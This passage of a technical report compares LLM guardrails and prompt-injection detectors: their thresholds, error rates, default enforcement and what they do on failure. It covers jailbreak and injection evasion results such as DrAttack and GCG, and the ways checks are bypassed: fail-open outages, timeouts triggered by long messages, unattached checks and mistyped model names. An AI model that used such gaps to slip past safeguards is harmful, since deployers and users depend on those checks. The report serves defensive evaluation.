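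A better threshold could fix the failure of a language model acting as a judge. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B whether a text contained an injection and used the probability of a "yes" as the score. At the threshold set on standalone prompts, it missed 81% of the instructions that change the model's answers and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. Nearly all the scores were low, but most attacks scored higher than most harmless documents, with an AUC of 0.91. A lower threshold would therefore catch more attacks while wrongly flagging fairly few additional harmless documents.

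Biswas then tested whether the missed attacks would have worked. Two small language models with no other defence had to summarise the documents containing all 210 planted instructions. The models followed 41% and 43% of the instructions. Of the attacks a detector missed, 38% to 44% worked, depending on the detector and model. The attacks that ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught were about as likely to work as those they missed, so these detectors were not just letting weak attacks through. They missed 53% to 68% of the attacks that worked, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed at least 97%.

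"Worked" here often means something mild, such as an answer full of emoji. More capable models may also follow fewer of these instructions. In the cost rule, a missed attack counts as the damage it would do multiplied by the chance that the model follows it, so a deployer with a more resistant model can set a higher threshold.

Different tests recommend wildly different thresholds for the same detector. The table shows five for ProtectAI v2.

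| Test data | Aim | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts (*PIDS-Bench*) | Highest F1 | 0.002 |
| Standalone prompts (Biswas) | 1% false positives | 0.028 |
| Jailbreak collection (Biswas) | 1% false positives | 0.053 |
| Prompts to a document-chat application (Gakh and Bahsi) | Highest F score, weighted towards precision | 0.999 |
| Emails and tables (Biswas) | 1% false positives | 1.000 (rounded) |

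The thresholds differ partly because their aims differ, but three rows with the same aim still range from 0.028 to 1.000. In *PIDS-Bench*, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, the lowest value, raised the detection rate from 86% to 91% but also raised the false-positive rate on the difficult prompts from 22% to 32%.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found the same dependence on traffic in LLM Guard's injection check, which uses this detector. They measured how many attacks the check could catch on three sets of text with a separate threshold for each.

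| Attacks and harmless text | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
| General collection of injections and harmless prompts | 33.3% |
| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | 20.6% |
| Injections and NotInject's harmless sentences | 0.3% |

On the general collection, LLM Guard did better than the two detectors that Akinrele and Gowda trained and chose for comparison. On the NotInject set it was almost useless, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught nothing. No threshold could give better results at those false-positive rates.

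The best detector changed as well. On the NotInject set, a simple word-frequency model best balanced the two kinds of error, ahead of models that did much better elsewhere. Akinrele and Gowda conclude that deployers can't choose a detector without knowing their traffic and how they weigh the two errors, but a maintainer has to choose both the detector and the threshold without that information.

### Defaults that could be better

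Better defaults may still be possible. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail with a default threshold of 0.25, chosen using validation data. The guardrail converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier turns the list into a score.

At the default threshold, the guardrail caught all 60 test prompts with gibberish endings generated by GCG and all 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, which it decodes before checking. It caught none of the 60 prompts made with DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into pieces and hides them in a harmless-looking template. Ahmed and colleagues then lowered the threshold.

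| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 0% |
| 0.07 | 0% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 100% |

They report that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, so the lower threshold added no false positives. If so, 0.25 was a poor threshold for these data.

This looks like a counterexample to *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers from the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI argue that reducing the amount of harmful content that gets through always has a downside, such as more blocked harmless content, less useful answers or longer delays. For a threshold, this is true only if some harmless messages score between the old value and the new one. In the earlier ten-message example, no harmless messages scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The trade-off begins when tightening the threshold further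 would also block harmless messages.

But Ahmed and colleagues probably overstate the gap. They give the guardrail's precision at 0.25 as 95.2%, which implies that it flagged roughly one harmless prompt in twenty. That can't be true of the same 2,000 prompts if none of them scored above 0.027. They also say that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, in which case a threshold of 0.03 would have missed them. And the harmless prompts were everyday requests from a single collection, with no set of difficult ones. A lower default would very likely catch more attacks, but it would probably also flag more harmless prompts.

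They also seem to have some doubt, since they recommend keeping 0.25 for most prompts and using 0.03 only when a prompt contains wording typical of DrAttack, such as a claim to be a researcher. If the lower threshold had no drawbacks, there would be no reason to keep the higher one. An attacker could also avoid the stricter threshold by leaving out that wording. *PIDS-Bench* raises the same concern about any threshold that depends on features an attacker controls.

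A threshold that depends on the text's source would be harder to exploit, because the application knows whether it is checking a user's message or a tool output. A package could use one threshold for chat messages and another for documents. But this would help only if the detector can tell attacks from harmless text in each source, and ProtectAI v2 could not do that on Biswas's documents.

The evidence for changing Rebuff's default is stronger. With GPT-4o as the rating model, Gakh and Bahsi's lower threshold raised the detection rate by 23 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 2.1 points. By the cost rule, the change is worthwhile at a base rate of 0.2% if a missed attack does more harm than about 46 false positives. Many deployers would consider a missed attack that harmful, but someone running a chatbot with nothing to steal might not.

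### The strictest setting

A deployer who worries mainly about attacks might choose the strictest setting available. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* reports the effects of doing this on three unnamed hosted platforms. The paper comes from Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing security products. Unit 42 finished the tests before March 10, 2025, so the platforms may have changed since.

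The team switched on every safety filter at its strictest level, then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in earlier research.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 91% | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 92% | 13.1% |

Platform 1 still let nearly half of the jailbreaks through, and its customers had no stricter setting to choose. Most of the attacks it missed used role play, for example by asking the model to answer as a character in a story.

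Platforms 2 and 3 differed by only two jailbreaks out of 123, which could easily be chance, but Platform 3 blocked about 22 times as many harmless prompts. Of its 131 false positives, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were code review requests. All six of Platform 2's false positives were code review requests. If one message in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 13% of Platform 2's flags would be correct, compared with less than 1% of Platform 3's.

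"Strictest" therefore refers to a position on each platform's own scale, not to a particular error rate. A customer of Platform 3 could probably have avoided many false positives by choosing a less strict setting, but Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 didn't test any other settings. A customer of Platform 1 who wanted to block more jailbreaks at input would have needed another check or a different platform.

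All three platforms ran the same language model, which blocked 109 of the 123 jailbreaks through its own safety training when the input filters were off. Of the jailbreaks that got past Platform 1's input filter, only five led to a harmful answer. None that got past the other two platforms' filters did. For a chatbot running on that model, most missed jailbreaks would have done no harm, and Platform 3's extra strictness would mainly have stopped people from getting help with mathematics.

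## Which checks run by default, and what happens when one flags a message or breaks?

Unit 42 switched on every filter before testing the three hosted platforms. Deployers of open-source packages usually have to switch on the checks they want, because most of these packages contain many checks but run none until a configuration file or a line of code lists them.

NeMo Guardrails has 33 built-in rails. Many can run at more than one point, for example on both the user's input and the model's reply, so NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 78 names that a deployer can put in the configuration file. Of these, 32 are for inputs, 35 for outputs and 11 for documents retrieved from a knowledge base. LLM Guard similarly runs only the scanners that the deployer's code lists.

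Deployers have good reasons not to run every check. Many of NeMo's rails send the text to another company's service, which requires an account and may breach the deployer's privacy rules. False positives also add up across checks, as they do across the chunks of a long message. Ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages will together wrongly flag almost 10% of them.

### Azure's filters are on from the start

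Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, instead applies a default policy to every model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text models, the policy covers the following.

| What the filter looks for | Text it checks | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm | Prompts and replies | Medium or high severity |
| Jailbreaks | Prompts | A yes-or-no verdict |
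| Known text and code, such as song lyrics | Replies | A yes-or-no verdict |

Microsoft's examples show what the "medium" setting blocks. The filter allows "I hate you! You are so stupid," which Microsoft rates as low severity, but blocks a statement that old people belong in nursing homes and not in jobs. Another low-severity example is a person who describes self-loathing after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The strictest setting would block that request for help, which is a strong argument for a default of medium.

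The policy has no entry for indirect attacks, Microsoft's term for instructions that a third party hides in a document. An assistant that summarises emails therefore has a default check for jailbreaks in the prompt, but none designed for instructions hidden in an email. Developers can turn on a check for indirect attacks, but Microsoft says it works only if the application marks where each document begins and ends in the prompt.

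Azure customers can change the severity level themselves for certain models, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or to have them label content without blocking it.

### Checks that are on but never see the message

LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, does not run a configured check on every request by default. A gateway is a server that passes requests from applications to models, and LiteLLM's can run checks on the way. Each check in its configuration file has a setting called "default_on", which is false unless the deployer changes it. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails - Quick Start*, a check with this setting off runs only when it is named, for example in the request. If a company's security team adds an injection check to the gateway but an application team never names it in its requests, the application's messages go to the model unchecked.

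AISIX, a gateway from the software company API7, has a similar gap. In the open-source version, a deployer must attach each declared check to something, such as a model or a caller's key. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the gateway's documentation, explains that an unattached check inspects no traffic but is still a valid configuration, although the gateway logs a single warning. Deleting a model also deletes its attachment, which can leave a check inspecting no traffic.

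Even an attached check may not cover all traffic. AISIX lets a deployer put several models in a group and send requests to the group, but a check attached to one model doesn't run on requests that reach that model through the group. AISIX also runs no checks on files that pass through its file-upload routes, and its usage records don't show that these files went unchecked.

When OpenAI's package protects an agent, it runs the prompt-injection check before and after every tool call, but runs other checks, including the jailbreak check, only on the agent's initial input and final output. If a deployer enables only the jailbreak check, nothing screens the tool outputs, where indirect injections arrive.

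### What a flag does

By default, OpenAI's package doesn't raise an exception when a check flags an agent's tool call or its output. Instead, according to OpenAI, it rejects that call or output and lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. This limits the damage from a false positive, because the agent may be able to finish the rest of the task. However, the agent also keeps running after a real attack, though without the text that contained it. Deployers can choose to stop the agent instead.

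A flag can also affect later messages. Chat applications usually resend the whole conversation with each new message, so a blocked message that stays in the history goes back to the model every time. OpenAI's example code avoids this by adding a user's message to the history only after the checks have passed. AISIX checks the entire conversation by default, and *Guardrail Behavior* warns that one old message can block every later request in a session. With a detector that produces many false positives, a single error could therefore make a long conversation unusable.

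Azure returns an error when it blocks a prompt. When it blocks a reply, it marks the response as filtered, and the request can still succeed. If the application streams the reply, the user sees everything up to the point where the filter stops it. Code that checks only for errors would miss the filtering and might present a partial reply as complete.

Guardrails AI's migration guide lists an exception as the default for a validator with no action set, but the *Use on_fail Actions* page still lists "noop". In that page's example, a validator checks a sentence containing a name and an email address for personal data. Validation fails, but the package returns the sentence unchanged and the example code prints "guarded just fine".

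The migration guide is more likely to be right about current versions because it describes a deliberate change, while the other page may be out of date. A deployer can avoid the question by setting the action explicitly. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for more complex applications because they give the deployer's code more control.

### Detecting attacks without stopping them

The security company Mend publishes a package whose configuration files closely resemble OpenAI's, but flagging a message has the opposite effect by default. Each check has a "suppress_enforcement" setting. Mend's *Prompt Injection* lists its default as true, so the package records a detected injection but lets the request continue. Mend's *Jailbreak Detection* lists the same default.

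The sample configurations for both checks set it to false. A deployer who copies the injection sample gets a check that blocks messages scoring 0.6 or more. If the configuration gives only the check's name, injection detection still runs with the same detector and threshold, but it blocks nothing.

The guardrail in Cisco's DefenseClaw, a security tool for AI agents, is off by default. Its default mode is "observe", so a deployer who only switches the guardrail on gets a record of its verdicts without any enforcement.

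The argument for logging flags before blocking anything is that maintainers don't know how many false positives a check will produce in a particular application. ProtectAI v2 flagged at least one harmless output in 69% of AgentDojo's tasks. Blocking from the first day would have broken the agent, whereas a deployer who saw the flags in a log could change the detector before any user noticed. AISIX blocks by default, but *Guardrail Behavior* recommends using AISIX's monitoring mode to tune a check on real traffic before enforcing it.

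Logging flagged messages without blocking them works only if someone reads the log and then turns on blocking. Until then, even a detector that detects 99% of attacks stops none of them. The log also needs to include scores if the deployer is going to compare thresholds. The result that Mend documents for its injection check gives a yes-or-no verdict and the time taken, but no score. A deployer can count how many messages the check flags at a threshold of 0.6, but can't tell from those results how many it would flag at 0.8.

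Blocking by default is safer for a deployer who never returns to the settings, because people complain about wrongly blocked messages but not about flagged messages that get through. A package could instead set no default, as OpenAI's jailbreak check does for its threshold, so that every deployer has to choose.

### What happens when a check can't run

When a check breaks, OpenAI's package fails open by default and reports the check as "not triggered". OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although in safety engineering the term usually means that a broken system goes into a harmless state, like a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. OpenAI calls the optional strict mode "Fail-Secure".

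Mend's *Error handling* describes the same two modes, also with the permissive one as the default. But Mend marks the result as a failed execution and includes the original error when useful, so an application can tell a broken check from a harmless message even though the request still goes through unchecked.

NeMo handles failures differently depending on the check. Its jailbreak detection fails open if the detector's server is unreachable, takes too long or returns an error. NeMo logs the failure but returns no error to the application, and NVIDIA warns that an outage therefore removes the protection "without a visible signal". For most other failures inside a rail, NVIDIA says the user gets an internal-error message instead of a normal answer. A deployer who tested an outage with a different rail could wrongly conclude that the jailbreak check would also stop the conversation.

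Azure fails open too. According to Microsoft's documentation from November 2025, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response has a success status code and includes the model's full reply. The only sign of the failure is the code "content_filter_error" inside the response, so an application that doesn't check for it will treat the unfiltered reply like any other.

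LiteLLM has no single answer, because each check has its own default.

| Check in LiteLLM | Default when the service is unavailable | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Generic connection to any guardrail service | Block | Block on any error |
| Gray Swan Cygnal | Let through | Let through, including replies without a usable score |
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Block | Always block on configuration errors |

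LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* explains that the generic connection fails closed because a guardrail is usually a security control. It advises deployers to change this only if availability matters more to them than security. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* gives no reason for failing open by default. The difference may have come from the companies whose services the checks call, or from whoever wrote each integration. Either way, a company that replaced its own service with Gray Swan's could unintentionally change what happens in an outage.

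A setting may also have no effect in an older version. The monitoring company Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the generic connection's "fail_on_error" setting but ignore it. LiteLLM says that those versions already blocked messages on errors, so a deployer who set one to let messages through when the guardrail fails would probably still have them blocked.

In a rare reversal, AISIX's maintainer changed this default in version 0.11.0. Before then, a check that depended on an outside service let requests through during an outage unless the deployer had chosen otherwise. The gateway now blocks those requests, according to *Guardrail Behavior*.

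Any-guardrail's wrapper for SusFactor also fails closed if the detector returns no scores. *SusFactor* says that the wrapper then marks the message as unsafe and adds a note that it couldn't read a result. Gray Swan's check in LiteLLM would let a message through after a similarly empty reply.

### The case for each choice

The usual argument for failing open is that a guardrail is an extra layer, so its failure shouldn't stop the whole application. If a hospital's scheduling assistant depends on an outside injection detector and fails closed, a problem at the detector's company stops patients from booking appointments. The usual argument for failing closed is that attacks can also arrive during an outage.

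For short, random outages, neither argument matters much. The application in the earlier example receives 10,000 messages a day, with a base rate of 0.2%, a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Suppose the check is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month.

| In a month of 300,000 messages | From the check's normal errors | Added by outages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, if it fails open | 60 | About 0.5 |
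| Harmless messages blocked, if it fails closed | About 9,000 | About 300 |

Failing open or closed adds few errors to those the check makes when it is working. Failing closed may still feel worse, because all 300 blocked messages could come within the same 43 minutes.

The calculation assumes that attackers cannot influence when the check fails, which may be wrong. NeMo's perplexity check averages about two seconds when run in a separate container without a GPU, and NVIDIA notes that text beyond 1,024 tokens takes longer. If the deployer's time limit is only slightly above two seconds, an attacker might get a message past the check by making it very long. A check that fails closed would block the same message.

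It also assumes that someone notices the failure and fixes it. A wrong setting can disable a check for months, and if the check fails open, it misses every attack in that time, or 600 a month in this example. If it fails closed, the application stops working on the first message, so the deployer finds the mistake almost immediately. This is the best argument for failing closed, and it applies even to an application that could safely tolerate an occasional unchecked message.

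Deployers using the Prisma AIRS check in LiteLLM can choose to let messages through when Palo Alto Networks' service is unavailable, but LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* says that configuration errors always block messages. This seems better than treating all failures alike, because outages usually end on their own, but someone has to correct a wrong setting.

Failing open can still slow an application down. According to LiteLLM's documentation, Gray Swan's check waits up to 30 seconds for a reply by default. If the service accepts connections but never answers, every message could be delayed by 30 seconds and then go through unchecked. A shorter time limit would reduce the delay but make the check easier to bypass with a message that takes a long time to check. LiteLLM's generic connection can retry a check that timed out, but each retry gets the full time limit, so with a five-second limit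 and one retry, the user may wait ten seconds.

### One mistyped model name

Suppose a deployer adds OpenAI's jailbreak check with a threshold of 0.7 and wants gpt-5-mini to judge the messages, but types "gpt-5-mni". OpenAI uses an invalid model name as its example of an error that the default mode tolerates.

For each message, the package requests a score from a model that doesn't exist. The request fails, so there is no score to compare with 0.7. The package reports that the check was not triggered, and the application's main model, whose name is spelled correctly, answers as usual.

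A quick test might not reveal the problem. The deployer asks about the weather and gets an answer, then tries a well-known jailbreak and gets a refusal. Both results are expected, but the refusal comes from the main model's own safety training. The model in Unit 42's tests refused most jailbreaks without any input filter, so a similar model would probably refuse this one whether or not the check worked. The test has to confirm that the package raised its exception, not just that the user received no harmful answer.

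A log that records only flags would be empty, which could also mean that nobody had attacked the application. An empty log can still be informative if the deployer knows roughly what the detector's false-positive rate is. At a rate of 3%, the chance of 200 harmless messages producing no flags is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. This wouldn't work for a detector like the smaller Prompt Guard 2, which flagged none of Liu's harmless tool outputs.

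Logging every check on every request, with a separate entry for "could not run", would be more reliable. If the jailbreak check were broken for a day with 10,000 messages, the log would show 10,000 jailbreak checks that could not run and none that finished. Mend's marker for failed executions provides this information directly. With OpenAI's package, the deployer could turn on strict mode during testing, so that a broken check raises an exception on the first message, and then decide whether to keep it on in production. Sending a known attack through the live application every hour would also catch a check that breaks later, as long as an alert goes out when the package doesn't flag the attack.

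The gateways already record some of this. LiteLLM writes a critical-level log entry each time its generic connection lets a message through after an error, so deployers can set an alert. According to LiteLLM, its responses also carry a header listing the checks it applied. AISIX counts the messages that bypassed a check and adds the reason for the bypass to the request's usage record. An empty reason doesn't prove that the gateway checked everything, according to *Guardrail Behavior*.

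Some packages catch misspelled names in their settings before any message arrives. NeMo rejects a configuration if the line that enables a content-safety check refers to a model that isn't defined elsewhere in the configuration. LiteLLM versions 1.111.0 and later do not save a user's or team's settings if they include an unknown check name, such as "aporia-pre-guardd".

These tests catch only some mistakes. NVIDIA's NeMo checks that the address of its jailbreak server starts with "http://" or "https://". If the deployer types port 1338 where the server uses 1337, the address passes, but the connection fails and the jailbreak check lets every message through. NeMo logs these failures, but a deployer who doesn't read the log may not notice them.

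### The defaults side by side

No product in the table does all three of these things: check messages without any setup, block what it flags, and block messages when a check fails. Azure comes closest for a deployer who does nothing, but its filters fail open, letting messages through when a check fails. AISIX and LiteLLM's generic connection fail closed, but only after the deployer has made sure the check runs.

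| Product | What runs | After a flag | When a check can't run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Harm filters and jailbreak detection on all text models | Returns an error or cuts off the reply | Lets the text through, with a note in the response |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Checks in the configuration file | Raises an exception | Lets the message through as "not triggered" |
| Mend | Checks in the configuration file | Records the flag and continues | Lets the message through and marks the check as failed |
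| NeMo, jailbreak detection | Only if listed | Blocks | Lets the message through and logs the failure |
| NeMo, most other rails | Only if listed | Blocks or alters the text | Returns an error message or blocks |
| LiteLLM, generic connection | Only when requested by name | Blocks if the service says so | Blocks |
| LiteLLM, Gray Swan | Only when requested by name | Blocks, replaces the reply or only logs, as configured | Lets the message through and logs the failure |
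| AISIX, from version 0.11.0 | Only if attached | Blocks | Blocks |
| Any-guardrail, SusFactor | When the application calls it | Returns "unsafe" for the application to act on | Returns "unsafe" if there are no scores |

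## What does the documentation tell deployers about the defaults?

Most thresholds are easy to find in the documentation, but the error rates they produce usually aren't. To judge a default, a deployer needs the threshold, the reason for it, its error rates, the data behind those rates and advice on changing it. Of the ten pages in the table below, only NVIDIA's page on NeMo's jailbreak rules covers all five. NVIDIA derives the numbers in an odd way and gives only one sentence of tuning advice, but a deployer can see in advance that the first rule misses more than two thirds of jailbreaks.

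The page for Guardrails AI's *Detect Jailbreak* validator is more typical. It gives the default threshold of 0.9 and the hint "Lower is more sensitive", but not how many jailbreaks the validator catches at that or any other threshold. It also omits the validator's performance score of 0.81, which appears on a separate website, Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*.

| Page | Threshold | Reason | Error rates at that threshold | Test data | Tuning advice |
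|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, jailbreak rules | 89.79 and 1845.65 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direction only |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 0.5, in an example | No | No | No | Change the match type |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks | 0.7, in an example | No | No, only at other points | Yes | Yes, in one version |
| Guardrails AI, jailbreaks | 0.9 | No | No | No | Direction only |
| Guardrails AI, prompt injection | 0.8 | No | No | No | No |
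| Mend, jailbreaks | 0.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Any-guardrail, Prompt Guard 2 | None, uses the likelier label | No | Yes | Names only | No |
| Meta, Prompt Guard 2 | No | No | No | No | Retrain on the application's data |
| Check Point | Level L4 | No | In words | No | In words |
| Cloudflare | Several examples | In words | No | No | Five-step procedure |

Check Point describes level L2 as producing "some false positives", which could mean that it flags one harmless message in 1,000 or one in 20. A published rate with its measurement date would be more useful to customers, even though it would soon be outdated because Check Point updates its guardrails daily.

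Anulum, a much smaller project, does better. Its *Prompt-injection & jailbreak input guard* explains that the default detector, ProtectAI v2, was the only freely available one in its tests that kept false positives low. ProtectAI v2 flagged none of Anulum's harmless prompts, but it detected only 37% of attacks made with PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting a jailbreak until another complies. The deepset detector caught 98% of the same attacks but flagged 58% of the harmless prompts. Because the page publishes these results, a deployer can see how much detection Anulum gave up and disagree with its choice. Liu's results on tool outputs show that the false positive rate would not be zero everywhere.

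### Speed figures and accuracy figures

Protect AI's page on LLM Guard's prompt-injection check lists eight speed tests on four types of cloud server, with and without a faster format for running the model. Average times range from under 8 to 421 milliseconds. The page gives no accuracy figures, and Protect AI writes only "We are still testing it" about the detector's quality.

The speed table has a "QPS" column, which normally means queries per second, but it seems to count tokens or characters instead of messages. It gives 1,804 for a server that takes 213 milliseconds per message. At that speed, a server handling one message at a time would get through fewer than five a second. The figure of 1,804 is the input length, 384, divided by the time in seconds.

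The detector's accuracy figures are in Protect AI's model card, which is on a different website from the LLM Guard page. The card also warns that the detector doesn't catch jailbreaks, but the LLM Guard page links to JailbreakChat as its example of the attacks the check is for. A deployer who read only the LLM Guard page could reasonably expect the detector to catch jailbreaks.

Any-guardrail's *Prompt Guard 2* page reports a false-positive rate of 3.2% on NotInject's harmless sentences and a recall of 97.3% on Gandalf, a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Both figures are based on the verdict the package returns, so they describe its performance at the default settings.

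The page also gives an F1 score of 0.235 on a collection of injections published by the company deepset. If every flag was correct, the detection rate was F1 / (2 − F1), or about 13%. Prompt Guard 2 rarely flags harmless text, so the actual rate is probably close to that. The same detector with the same verdict rule therefore catches nearly all the injections in the Gandalf collection but very few of deepset's, so a deployer who saw only the Gandalf figure would be badly misled.

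The page doesn't give sample sizes. The two percentages are consistent with 3 false positives among 95 sentences and 109 detections among 112 attacks. If those are the real counts, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 9%.

Meta's page for the detector gives no error rates and recommends further training on data from the application. The model card, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, reports results on a private benchmark, including recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Groq, which hosts the model, lists that recall as 88.7% in its own *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. This figure applies at the threshold that produces 1% false positives on the test data, and that threshold may not be the 0.5 that any-guardrail uses.

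### Which scores any-guardrail will compare

Any-guardrail keeps its figures in a registry that enforces its rule for comparing scores. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* requires the scores to share the same metric, threshold policy, harness (the program that ran the test), dataset revision and label mapping. ToxicChat, for example, has two revisions, so two scores on it may come from different data. The label mapping records which labels count as an attack or as harmful, a choice that nearly doubled Qwen Guard's recall in the earlier test.

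The threshold policy is probably the easiest condition to overlook. With c attacks caught, m attacks missed and w harmless messages wrongly flagged,

F1 = 2c / (2c + m + w)

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector from the ten-message example at the start (detector A) catches two attacks, misses one and wrongly flags one message, so its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67. At 0.7, it no longer flags that harmless message, and its F1 rises to 0.80, the highest it can reach at any threshold. A hypothetical detector B scores the three attacks 0.95, 0.88 and 0.60, two of the harmless messages 0.70 and 0.55, and the rest below 0.5.

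| Detector | F1 at 0.5 | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.80, at a threshold of 0.7 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.86, at a threshold of 0.6 |

B is better in both columns. But if A's developer publishes the best possible F1 and B's developer publishes F1 at 0.5, A ranks first, by 0.80 to 0.75, in a table that puts both numbers in one column. The best possible F1 cannot be lower than F1 at 0.5, because 0.5 is one of the thresholds in the search.

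The rule counts two unspecified dataset revisions as equal, so the software could rank scores from different versions of a dataset together. The results for Prompt Guard 2 and several other detectors list the revision as "unspecified". This problem matters less for results from a single harness, which probably used the same copy throughout.

Detectors with similar F1 scores can also differ in the error a deployer cares about. On BIPIA's tables, the registry lists an F1 of 0.91 for PIGuard and 0.88 for the deepset detector. Both scores come from Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, in which the deepset detector wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless prompts as PIGuard. This difference barely affects F1 because attacks outnumbered harmless prompts two to one, so even a check that flagged everything would have scored 0.80.

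### Tests on data the detector has already seen

The registry flags a result if the detector's training data overlaps with the test data, and the table marks these results "overlap". The figures come from *Prompt Guard 2* and three similar pages, *Deepset*, *Jasper* and *PIGuard*.

| Detector | F1 on deepset's collection | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Gandalf attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
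| deepset | 0.992 (overlap) | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| JasperLS | 0.983 (overlap) | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.800 | 8.4% (overlap) | 95.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.235 | 3.2% | 97.3% |

Without the flags, a deployer might pick the deepset detector for its nearly perfect score in the first column. The flag shows that the detector had an advantage there, and the next column shows how it performs on unfamiliar harmless text. But deployers can't tell from the flag how much the overlap raised a score, and removing the flagged results leaves only PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 to compare on deepset's collection.

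A missing flag is less reliable, and deployers should take it to mean only that nobody has recorded an overlap. PIGuard's BIPIA scores have no flag, although Liu found BIPIA texts in PIGuard's training data. The registry may be using a narrow definition of overlap, because BIPIA's test attacks weren't in that data. But NotInject's sentences weren't in it either, and PIGuard's NotInject score is flagged.

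The registry also has no results yet for the hosted services *Azure Prompt Shields* and *Lakera Guard*. Any-guardrail shows a missing score as a dash rather than a zero, which would look like a perfect result in a column of false-positive rates. Guardrails that return only a verdict, without a score, can still have useful figures. *Llama Guard*, for example, flags 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts and 12.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench, another test of unnecessary refusals, according to its page.

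### OpenAI's advice to start at 0.7

OpenAI gives the clearest advice on setting a threshold for a score generated by a language model. On its jailbreak page, it tells deployers to "Start at 0.7", raise the threshold to 0.8–0.9 "to reduce false positives in benign-but-edgy prompts", and lower it towards 0.6 "to catch more subtle attempts". Another OpenAI version of the page documents extra settings but omits this advice.

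The documentation also says that smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier. The sample configuration next to this advice uses a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, with the general starting value of 0.7.

Both versions report the same benchmark.

| Judging model | AUC | Flags that are correct, at 90% detection | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Median time |
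|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 83.2% | 0% | 7.1 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 99.9% | 100% | 3.0 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.928 | 96.8% | 0% | 1.5 s |

Without error rates for particular thresholds, a deployer can't tell how raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 would affect errors. With the default model, even a threshold of 0.9 could not hold false positives to 1% and still catch attacks. Switching to gpt-4.1 would do both on this data, but would about double the waiting time.

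The test data also limit what the benchmark can show about "benign-but-edgy" prompts. OpenAI took harmless requests from WildGuardMix, left out those written in an adversarial style, and had gpt-4.1 expand each remaining one into a five-turn conversation. The data therefore probably lack innocent role-play requests, which a jailbreak check could easily flag by mistake. Three quarters of the attacks in the pool came from one collection, Red Queen, so a judging model could do well partly by recognising the style of a few sources, and might do worse on a deployer's traffic.

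### Cloudflare's log-first procedure

Cloudflare gives no error rates either, but it tells deployers how to find a threshold on their own traffic. Lower scores indicate a more likely attack, so a rule of "less than 40" flags every prompt that scores from 1 to 39. The deployer starts with a rule like this set only to log, then reviews the flagged prompts and their scores. The deployer lowers the limit, for example to 25, if many of the flagged prompts are legitimate, or raises it, for example to 50, if attacks are getting through. Once the results look right, the deployer changes the action from logging to blocking.

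The starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Cloudflare calls 40 a moderate threshold in this procedure, but elsewhere on the page it gives 30 as the moderate threshold and describes it as a good balance for most applications. The difference matters mainly if the deployer copies a number without completing the review.

The procedure is much better at finding false positives than missed attacks. The log contains only prompts the rule flagged, so an attack that scores 60 never appears in it. Deployers could partly correct this by also logging a random sample of unflagged prompts, or by sending known attacks through the application and looking up their scores.

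Cloudflare also suggests alternatives to a stricter threshold. A deployer can send medium-risk prompts to a challenge that tests whether the sender is a bot, or block a prompt only if it looks like an injection and probably came from a bot. The second rule should reduce false positives, but it would let through injections typed by hand.

Other hosted services support parts of the same process. AWS Bedrock has a "Detect (no action)" setting for prompt attacks. Microsoft advises customers with persistent errors to adjust the severity level, add blocklists or define their own categories, and then to document and report any remaining errors.

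### What tuning asks of a deployer

Running a test takes little time. In Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026), Rob Geada tested two NeMo configurations on a laptop, one that uses text patterns and one that uses a detector based on DeBERTa. The longer test took just under three minutes.

| Check | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy | Median time per prompt |
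|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 16.5% | 3.3% | 51.1% | 14 ms |
| DeBERTa | 82.3% | 2.3% | 88.9% | 45 ms |

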